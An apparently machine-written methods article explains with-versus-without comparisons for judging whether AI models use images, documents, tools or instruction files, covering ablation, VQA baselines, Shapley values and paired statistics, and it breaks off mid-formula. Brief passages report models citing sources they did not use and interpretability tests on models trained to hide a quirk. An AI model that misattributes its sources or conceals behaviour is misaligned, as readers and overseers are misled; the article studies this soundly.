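# Testing whether a model uses a resource by comparing it with and without that resource

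## The comparison and its basic terms

People often give an AI model material along with a task, such as an image, a few documents, or a file of instructions. The model may use that material or answer from what it learned in training, and people can rarely tell which from the answer alone. The usual test is to run the model with and without the material and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about X-rays correctly when it receives the images, and 55 of the same 100 when it receives only the questions. Several explanations fit these scores. The model may have read the X-rays for 15 questions and guessed at the rest. It may have looked at every image but been able to get most of the answers without them. Or the absence of the images may have confused it and lowered its second score.

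A *resource* is anything a model receives beyond the task, such as an X-ray. The model has the resource in the *with-arm* and lacks it in the *without-arm*. The word "arm" comes from clinical trials, where one arm takes the drug and the other does not. The *gap* is the with-arm score minus the without-arm score. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer as if they had seen an image, uses $M(x_i, q_i)$ for the response of model $M$ to question $q_i$ when it receives image $x_i$, and $M(\emptyset, q_i)$ for its response to the same question when the image is missing.

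Let $s$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Over $n$ questions,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s\big(M(x_i, q_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s\big(M(\emptyset, q_i)\big),$$

which for the X-rays is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15.

The empty-set sign doesn't show what the experimenter put in the image's place. This replacement is the *stand-in*, and it might be an empty slot in the input, a blank picture or another patient's X-ray. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) ran models without images under two kinds of prompt, and accuracy was markedly lower when the prompt told the models to guess than when it implied that an image was there. So one model can have two without-arm scores on the same set of questions, and therefore two gaps.

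In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) make this comparison on PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about images from Polish life and language. Their without-arm keeps the prompt word for word and drops the image. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 65.93 percent with the images and 27.94 percent without them; random answering would score 16.79 percent. The researchers conclude from drops of this size that the models rely heavily on the images. Any part of the input can serve as the resource, and they also tested the question by removing it while keeping the image and answer options. GPT-5.4 still got 47.74 percent of the multiple-choice items right, compared with 62.52 percent with the full input, so the question mattered less than the image on those items. The scoring rule for them would give random guessing less than one percent.

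The same design applies to several kinds of system. A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text and answers in text. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search component picks documents from a collection and a language model writes its answer from them, often with citations. An *agent with tools* works in steps and can use a search engine, a calculator or a program, reading each result before it continues. An *agent skill* is a set of written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts, which an agent loads when given such a task. In the without-arm, an agent runs with the tool switched off or the skill left out.

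Nor does the score have to be right or wrong. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

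$$\log p(a \mid \text{input}) = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid \text{input}, a_{<t})$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4 and its log-probability is about −0.92. An X-ray could raise the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the model's answer. The log-probability would then differ with and without the X-ray, even though accuracy would stay the same.

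### Why it matters

People who read a model's answer about an image tend to assume that the model used the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, call it a silent failure when the model did not, because an answer not based on the image looks the same as a correct one until the image matters. Asadi found that leading models readily describe images nobody supplied, including clinical findings, and that one model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any X-rays. A hospital that chose a system by its rank on that benchmark would have no evidence that the system can read an X-ray.

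Citations raise the same worry for text. Readers assume that the model based a sentence on the source it cites, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes as a critical but unverified assumption. The model may have written the answer from memory and attached a plausible document afterwards. A citation can therefore be correct, because the passage supports the sentence, but still unfaithful, because the model did not use the passage to write it.

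Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model's citation moves to another passage when words from its answer are added there. They gave a model a question and five passages, copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When asked again, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citations for between 9 and 15 percent of claims moved to the passage with the copied words. The experiment shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it does not trace where each original answer came from. Still, a citation that moves because of four copied words is poor evidence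 of the answer's source. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

### Ablation, outside and inside the network

In machine learning, an *ablation* is the removal of something to see what changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, borrowing it from the surgical removal of tissue. Researchers now use it for almost any experiment with a piece missing. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) notes that the word is used for tuning a model's settings, leaving out a module, altering the input image and setting trained weights to zero.

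Removing an external resource is an ablation of the input. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) gives two reasons to ablate an input. Ablation can show which parts of the input are necessary for a prediction, and it can reveal that a model relies on information it should not use. For example, masking the object in a photograph tests whether a classifier can still identify the object from the background.

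Removing a part inside the network is a different experiment, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares to the study of brain lesions. Researchers overwrite a component's activity with zeros, an average, random noise or the values from another input, and see which behaviour gets worse. This experiment also needs something to replace what was removed, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a neutral state for the component.

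It is also easy to remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined an obvious way to switch off one attention head, a unit that moves information between words, in the small language model GPT-2. The code zeroed a slice of the output after the network had mixed all the heads together, so it did not isolate a single head. Its results barely correlated with those of a corrected version (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. With the corrected code, removing the top five heads affected a copying task far more than removing random sets of five. However, the evidence that these heads served copying in particular was weak, and it weakened further in a larger rerun.

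An experimenter who withholds an X-ray can confirm that it is gone by looking at the input. Withholding it tests whether the network's behaviour depends on this X-ray being there, whichever components handle it, whereas disabling an attention head tests what that component contributes to the behaviour.

### Early baselines without the full input

The comparison became common in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions and told the people writing them to ask only questions that required the image. A model given the question and the image answered 57.75 percent correctly, and a model given only the question answered 50.39 percent correctly. People answered 83.30 percent correctly with the image and 40.81 percent without it. Without the image, the model beat people by almost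 ten points, presumably because it had learned from training on the dataset which answers tend to go with which questions.

This without-arm was a second model, trained from the start on questions alone. Most of the early baselines work this way. They measure how well a model can learn to answer from the rest of the input, which is slightly different from how much a particular finished model's performance drops without the resource.

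Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, explained where the score of a blind model, which sees only the question, came from. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87 percent of the time, because the question writers could see the image and seldom asked about things that were not in it. To remedy this, they balanced the data. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 similar images, and picked an image for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one of each pair wrong. On the balanced set, the blind model's accuracy fell from 48.2 to 43.0 percent, while that of the best model with images fell only from 60.4 to 59.1 percent.

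Goyal and colleagues say that comparing a model with a question-only version measures how far the model has succeeded in using the image. That is a strong interpretation, since their best model differed from the question-only model in design as well as in access to the image. The performance gap was smaller between two models of similar design in their study, one with an image channel and one without.

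In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) targeted the habits directly. They re-divided both datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test sets. For example, "tennis" was the most common sports answer in one set and "skiing" in the other. The like-for-like pair then scored as follows (percent correct).

| Dataset | Question and image | Question only | Gap |
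|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.40 | 48.23 | 6.17 |
| Balanced | 51.61 | 43.01 | 8.60 |
| Original, re-divided | 23.51 | 20.16 | 3.35 |
| Balanced, re-divided | 19.73 | 15.95 | 3.78 |

Performance collapsed both with and without the image. The model with the image had been relying on the same habits as the model without it, but the six-point gap between them on the original data could not show how much.

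Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied a version of this comparison to natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, they trained a classifier that never saw the premise and tested it on ten datasets. On six, it clearly beat a baseline that always chose the most common label. On the widely used SNLI dataset, it scored 69.00 percent, against the baseline's 34.28 percent.

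Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the clues to the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding "not", and they wrote a merely possible statement by adding a purpose, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into easy items, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. A leading system that also saw the premise scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The hypothesis-only baseline is still used, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

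In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) studied models that answer questions about a passage. They replaced the passages with unrelated material and retrained the models. On fill-in-the-blank questions about missing verbs in children's books, one model scored 55.7 percent with the question alone and 52.5 percent with the real passage, so it did worse with the passage than without it. On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, the score for word overlap with the right answer fell from 79.1 with the real passage to 4.0 without it. Part of that drop comes from the format, because the system had to answer by marking a stretch of the passage, which was now mostly random words. Kaushik and Lipton urged researchers to report such baselines for every new dataset and in every paper claiming progress on one.

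Models that write their answers freely don't need a passage to take them from. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer factual questions without documents. They called this *closed-book question answering*, after exams that students take from memory. Their best model scored 35.2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 41.5 for the best system that could consult documents. On WebQuestions, another question set, their model scored slightly higher than the best system with documents, 42.8 to 42.4.

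Those were different systems, so the differences are not gaps in the strict sense. *NanoKnow* (2026) runs both arms on each model in a family of small models of different sizes. Every model improves a good deal when it receives a passage containing the answer, but the relative improvement shrinks on average as the models grow, because larger models can already answer more of the questions without it. A small gap can therefore occur either because the model didn't need the passage or because the passage was useless.

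## What it means for a model to use a resource

People mean several things when they say that a model uses a resource, and a gap is good evidence for only some of them. Suppose a company gives an agent its travel policy and has the agent answer employees' questions about travel expenses. To say that the agent uses the policy could mean any of the following.

- *Access*: the agent can open the policy, because the file is in a folder it can reach.
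- *Invocation*, or *reading*: the agent opens the file, or calls a tool that searches it, before answering.
- *Sensitivity*: the agent's output changes when the policy or its content changes, for better or worse. With the file, for instance, it might start quoting clause numbers.
- *Benefit*: the agent answers more questions correctly with the file than without it.
- *Need*: the agent cannot answer correctly without the file. It needs the policy to give the company's limit for a hotel in Oslo, but probably not to say that employees should keep their receipts.

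An agent may need a policy file and never open it. It may also open the file and rewrite its whole answer without becoming more accurate. A log can show whether an agent opened a file, but images have no equivalent record because a vision-language model receives the image with the question, whether or not the image affects the answer.

The table shows what a gap implies under each meaning of "use", assuming that the comparison is fair and the result is not due to chance.

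| Meaning of "use" | Positive gap | Zero gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Likely | Unclear: the resource may never have arrived | Likely |
| Invocation or reading | Likely, but a log must confirm it | Unclear | Unclear: an unopened tool can still distract |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Unclear: changes may cancel out or leave the score alone | Yes |
| Benefit | Yes, on average | None on average | Harm, on average |
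| Need | Yes, for some questions | Not for questions the model got right without the resource | Same as for zero |

How much a model needs a resource depends on its score without the resource as well as on the gap between its two scores. The model that got 70 X-ray questions right with the images and 55 without them has the same gap as a model that gets 15 right with them and none without. The second model needed the images for every question it got right, while the first could get most of its 70 correct answers from the text alone.

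### From a gap to use

The usual argument for use has two premises and two conclusions.

1. The arms differ only in the resource.
2. The score differs reliably between the arms.
3. So the resource made the difference.
4. So the model used the resource's content.

The first premise fails when something else changes along with the resource, as in the early baselines, which trained a separate model for each arm. Replacing an X-ray with a blank picture may confuse the model and so lower the without-arm score. Differences in the prompt have a similar effect, as Asadi's two kinds of prompt showed. Researchers try to protect the premise with a *matched control*, a stand-in that has the same length and format as the resource but lacks its relevant content.

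The second premise is uncertain because a gap of several points can easily arise by chance, either from a small set of questions or from random variation between runs of the same model. The choice of score also matters, because a model's confidence may differ reliably between the arms even when its accuracy does not.

The first conclusion follows from the premises, but the second also assumes that the resource affected the score through its content. A retrieved document might help only because its topic makes the model more likely to recall a fact from training. Merely mentioning a tool in the prompt might make an agent work more carefully. Researchers can test this assumption with a *content swap*, which keeps the resource in place but changes its content.

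The argument still holds when a model can answer some questions without the resource, but its conclusion is narrower. In the X-ray case, the gap supports the claim that the images mattered for some questions, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 70 correct answers came from an image. Such questions do more to weaken the opposite argument, that no gap means no use. So does training that never rewarded the model for reading the resource, because a zero gap may then reflect the training rather than the quality of the resource.

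### From no gap to no use

The opposite argument, that a model did not use a resource because its score did not fall without it, is logically valid but often has a false premise. It assumes that if the model had used the resource, its score would have fallen without it.

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes two cases in which a model uses an image but scores the same without it. In the first, the model misreads the image and answers wrongly, and it also answers wrongly when the image is removed. The second comes from image-sentence alignment, where a model judges whether an image and a caption match. Given an image of a dog and a caption about a cat, the model compares them and correctly reports a mismatch. If the experimenter deletes the image, the model still reports a mismatch, and the answer is still scored as correct.

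Averages can also hide a model's use of a resource. If the resource corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, average accuracy is the same with and without it, even though the resource changed at least twenty answers.

### When either of two sources is enough

Redundancy is a more general problem. Suppose a model receives documents A and B, each of which states the answer, and it cannot answer without at least one of them. Let $v(S)$ be its score when it has the set of documents $S$, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1$. The gap for A is $v(AB) - v(B) = 0$, because the model still has B when A is removed. The gap for B is also zero. Someone who ran both tests might conclude that the model used neither document, even though it needs at least one of them to answer.

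The same problem arises in law. To decide whether a defendant caused a harm, English and American courts mostly ask whether it would have happened but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes how this but-for test fails under *overdetermination*, when each of two events is sufficient for the result. For example, if two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, removing one fire would not have saved the house, so by the test neither fire caused the damage. Courts reject that conclusion. Philosophers agree less about such cases. David Lewis, who built the best-known theory of causation on the but-for idea, thought that people have no clear judgement about them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

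One repair counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Each fire belongs to such a set, and so does each document. In practice, this means testing the effect of removing A when B is already gone. Another repair describes the effect in more detail, asking whether the house would have burned at the same time and in the same way. For a language model, this would mean comparing the exact wording of its answers rather than their correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that a detailed enough description makes everything a cause of everything else. Almost any edit to a prompt can change a word somewhere in the answer.

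Real documents often give the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents in which annotators had marked the evidence. One survey report gave the same figure, 92 percent of voters, in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34. The annotators had marked only the chart on page 7. In the main test sample from one benchmark, the study found an unmarked copy of a required fact for 19.5 percent of questions, and a human check suggested the true share was nearer 30 percent.

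The researchers then masked parts of the documents for questions that had such copies and that a model had answered correctly. When they hid only the marked evidence, four models still answered 76 to 94 percent of these questions correctly. When they hid every known copy, the models answered 20 to 53 percent correctly. For facts that appeared in only one place, the models answered 11 to 33 percent correctly after that place was hidden. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are very large. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of its questions correctly with every known copy hidden. It may have recalled or inferred some answers, or found copies that the annotators missed.

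Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether the answer needs a particular region of the document, whether it depends on the fact being somewhere in the document, and which copy of the fact the model read. Hiding the region tests the first, and hiding every copy of the fact tests the second. Neither test can answer the third.

Philosophers call a related problem *preemption*. Suppose the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. Only the first caused the damage, but by the but-for test, neither fire is a cause. Similarly, a model may take an answer from a retrieved passage that it would otherwise have recalled from memory. Removing the passage then makes no difference to the answer, even though the passage was its source. Lewis's later theory deals with preemption by altering a cause slightly instead of removing it. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle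 and Suzy's arrives first, a slight change to her throw would change how the bottle breaks, but a slight change to Billy's would not. Content swaps apply the same idea to models by changing what a resource contains instead of removing it.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Another response is to divide the credit between the sources. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group of players, does this by averaging over the orders in which the players could join. For source $i$ among $N$ sources,

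$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{i,\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{i,\pi})\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the orders and $S_{i,\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before $i$ in that order. Two documents have two possible orders. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = 0.5.$$

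The values add up to the full score of 1, whereas the two gaps added up to 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar example with three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leaving out any one of them does not lower the score, so each has a gap of zero. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.67.

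Parcalabescu and Frank adapted the method to models that take both images and text. In their measure, MM-SHAP, the players are text tokens and image patches. The computation hides different combinations of them and records how the model's output changes, such as the probability it assigns to a caption matching an image. The measure doesn't depend on whether the output is correct, so it can detect reliance on an image even when the answer is wrong. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples them. It then adds up the absolute Shapley values of the tokens and patches and reports each modality's share of the total.

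Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. In earlier experiments on the same benchmark, replacing the audio with noise or silence had barely changed models' scores, which suggested that the models made little use of it. Morais and Fuentes cut each recording into as many segments as there were text tokens, silenced some segments and masked some tokens, and measured how the model's support for its original answer changed. They ran the test with and without a worked example in the prompt. The audio's share of the total measured effect was between 0.21 and 0.23 for Qwen-Audio and between 0.47 and 0.50 for MU-LLaMA. Qwen-Audio relied less on the audio but was more accurate, answering 44 to 47 percent of questions correctly against 30 to 32 percent for MU-LLaMA.

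Qwen-Audio still used the audio, however. When it correctly named a bell sound, the segments that most increased its support for the word "bell" often lined up with the bell in the recording. Morais and Fuentes saw the same pattern in their other examples with a single distinct sound, although they found only 13 such questions. When they asked the model to describe recordings instead of choosing an answer, the audio's average share rose to 0.73. Reliance on audio therefore varied with the task as well as the model.

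The shares measure how sensitive the model is to each input, not how much each input helps. Because the calculation ignores signs, a segment that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards that answer. In MU-LLaMA, the negative contributions were as strong as the positive ones. The shares also always sum to 1, so they can look well balanced even when both inputs have only a tiny effect.

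Shapley values have limits of their own, which matter even for two documents. The same value of 0.5 fits three very different situations.

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Both | Gap when A is removed | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value alone cannot show whether sources duplicate each other or work together. *MinShap* (2026) points out more generally that an input can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known. When there are only a few sources, reporting the score for every combination is more informative than reducing the scores to a single number.

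The values also depend on what counts as a separate player. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a duplicate changes the credit given to everything else. If the model also receives document C, a copy of B, A's value drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although A hasn't changed.

Kumar and colleagues also object that the method often tests a model on inputs unlike its training data, such as recordings with random silences. The model's behaviour on those may reveal little about how it handles ordinary inputs. This is the problem of the stand-in again, and Morais and Fuentes say the best way to mask audio is still an open question. Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which they give credit to irrelevant inputs and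 none to relevant ones. And if a model read only document A, A's Shapley value is still 0.5 whenever document B would have worked just as well.

### Instructions followed without more success

The gap can also be zero when a model clearly responds to a resource but does not succeed more often. Software developers now often add a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a *repository*, the folder that holds a project's code. The file describes the project and instructs coding agents. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no such file, and on 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written one. The agents worked with no file, with a file written by a language model or, for the second set, with the developers' file.

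Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent. These differences could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21 respectively. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the files had no effect. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The model-written files also raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on the first set and 23 percent on the second.

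Agents given a file ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since a project whose file mentions uv presumably uses it. Even so, the changes in behaviour between the arms are clear evidence of sensitivity. The code overviews common in these files did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. One model spent extra steps finding and rereading a file that was already in its input.

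*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller study with repeated attempts. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times in each of three conditions, for 288 usable runs. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs with no file, 55.6 percent with the full file in every prompt, and 55.6 percent with notes it could look up. Codex passed 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 percent, in the same order. For two of the three repositories, the notes had roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the file, so the last two conditions differed in content as well as delivery.

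These results are weak evidence that the files have no effect. Khatri estimates that the differences are under 10 percentage points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but calculates that a study of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57 percent of the time. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for an agent that it passed or failed them in every condition, which left few tasks where the file could change the result.

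The gaps may be small partly because some attempts failed through mistakes of skill. Khatri looked at runs that had failed only a few tests and found errors, such as a bug in an otherwise complete feature, that no fact about the repository would have helped the model avoid. The instructions may also repeat information the model already has. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that are not already in the project's README, its general introduction, and they note that models may know common Python tools from training.

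A comparison can also measure something other than success, such as time. One repository's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the notes. Its average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds without the file to 2,066 with it and 2,032 with the notes. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it comes from a handful of tasks and a later look at the data. If it holds up, the file saved time without changing the success rate, and comparing success rates alone would have missed that benefit.

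### Tools that agents leave alone or misuse

When a resource is optional, the gap measures the effect of offering it, just as a clinical trial measures the effect of prescribing a drug when some patients never take the pills. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a *world model*, a simulator that predicts the result of an action. They tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks, including navigation and box-pushing puzzles, and on four sets of questions about images. In one condition the model could call the simulator, and in another it was not told about it. A third condition, used only for the interactive tasks, required the model to run the simulator before it acted.

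The simulator for the interactive tasks was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. But with access to it, six models had a lower average success rate, one had the same rate, and two improved by one or two points. For the questions about images, the simulator was a video generator, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point.

Part of the explanation is that many models hardly used the tool. On the image questions, five of the nine called it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and GPT-5 never called it. With the tool available, GPT-5's accuracy was still a point higher on one of the four question sets and a point lower on the other three. Since it ran no simulations, those differences must come from chance or from the longer prompt that described the tool. Someone looking only at the scores could have mistaken them for small effects of simulation.

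Other models called the simulator often and did no better. Llama-4-Maverick used it in 99.6 percent of the interactive tasks, and its average success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15 percent of the predictions they obtained. Some misread a simulated outcome, and others kept planning in loops without acting. Requiring simulation lowered average performance on the interactive tasks further. Runs with more calls also succeeded less often, but this is poor evidence that the calls did harm, because agents probably make more calls on hard tasks.

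Scores and call logs together distinguish two problems that can produce a similar gap between scores with and without the simulator. GPT-5 called the simulator too rarely on image questions, while Llama-4-Maverick made poor use of the results it got back.

### Interpretability tools and the transcript

Researchers have also run this comparison on *interpretability tools*, which describe what is happening inside an AI model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether three recent kinds of these tools help an agent predict how another model will behave. All three work from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text.

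They first built a large set of test questions with an automated procedure called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

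The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript of the original behaviour and judged whether a particular edit would change it. The claim that the edit would change the behaviour counted as true if the edit had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved it by at most 15. The predictor had only the transcript in the without-arm, and could also make up to five calls to one of the three tools in the with-arm. None of the tools improved its predictions, whether the model under study was Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

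The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. This is another case in which a model is sensitive to a resource but does not benefit from it on average.

- Helpful and misleading outputs may have cancelled out. Karvonen and colleagues found examples of both.
- The outputs may have repeated what was in the transcript. They usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see. For one tool, an automated judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the claims in which the edit had an effect.
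- Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need access to the network's weights or circuits.
- The information may be in the activations, and current tools may fail to extract it.
- The predictor may have needed better instructions for using the tools. The researchers tried to improve them by hand and with an overnight automated search, without success, which makes this less likely.
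- There may have been little room for improvement. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, and nobody knows the best achievable score.
- The behaviours may have been unsuitable. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. There the quirk showed up in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas the causes in this study were ordinary features of the prompt.

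The second explanation, redundancy, has the most direct support. A tool can describe a model accurately and still add nothing to a transcript that already contains the same facts. This also matters for how Anthropic uses these tools. The company cites their outputs in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about new models, often on questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the case studies in these cards include no comparison with a reader who has only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much of the evidence came from the tools.

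## Differences in accuracy: gains, losses and chance

When a comparison uses the same questions in both arms, each question falls into one of four cells. Suppose 500 questions turn out as follows.

| | Right with the resource | Wrong with the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 300 | 40 (losses) |
| Wrong without it | 60 (gains) | 100 |

The model answers 360 questions correctly with the resource and 340 without it, so its accuracy is 72 percent in one arm and 68 percent in the other. The 300 questions it gets right both times count towards both totals and cancel out. Only the gains and losses remain:

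$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{n} = \frac{60 - 40}{500} = 0.04$$

Many other combinations of gains and losses would give the same 4-point gap. The outcome could change for 20 questions, all for the better, or for 300 questions, with 160 gains and 140 losses. A developer deciding whether to supply the resource would treat these two cases very differently.

A resource can also raise accuracy on one type of question and lower it on another. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without a search tool on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, which a model should decline. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 24.0 percent on average, but it made the models 12.8 percent less accurate at declining the unanswerable ones. The overall difference in accuracy therefore depends on the share of unanswerable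 questions in the test, and a large enough share would reduce it to zero.

### How far a gap can stray by chance

Another 500 questions of the same type would give a somewhat different gap. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of this variation. To calculate it, score each question +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The average of these scores is the gap $g$, and with $b$ gains and $c$ losses the standard error is

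$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b + c}{n} - g^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 - 0.0016}{500}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2 points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap. The three results above then look like this, in percentage points.

| Gains | Losses | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
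| 60 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| 160 | 140 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −2.8 to 10.8 |

This is a *paired* standard error, because it compares the two answers to each question. An unpaired formula would treat the arms as if they had answered different questions, and would give 2.9 points instead of 2.0 for the 500 questions in the first table. The paired error is smaller because a question that is hard in one arm is usually hard in the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired version whenever practical. It also gives a version for questions that come in groups. Ten questions about the same passage, for example, carry less independent information than ten unrelated ones.

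*McNemar's test* looks only at the questions whose outcome changed. Questions with the same outcome in both arms carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. If the resource had no effect, each of the 100 changed questions would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

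$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(20 - 1)^2}{100} = 3.61,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. An exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models of Yiddish, computes the coin-toss probability directly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 comes up in about 5.7 percent of sets of 100 tosses.

The interval just excludes zero, but the test's p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The methods disagree because they use slightly different approximations, and the evidence is borderline by either. If a researcher picked whichever method gave the preferred result, the conclusion would depend on the choice of formula.

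### Random output

Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Let $p$ be its chance of answering a question correctly with the resource and $q$ its chance without it. Then

$$P(\text{gain}) = p(1 - q), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = q(1 - p),$$

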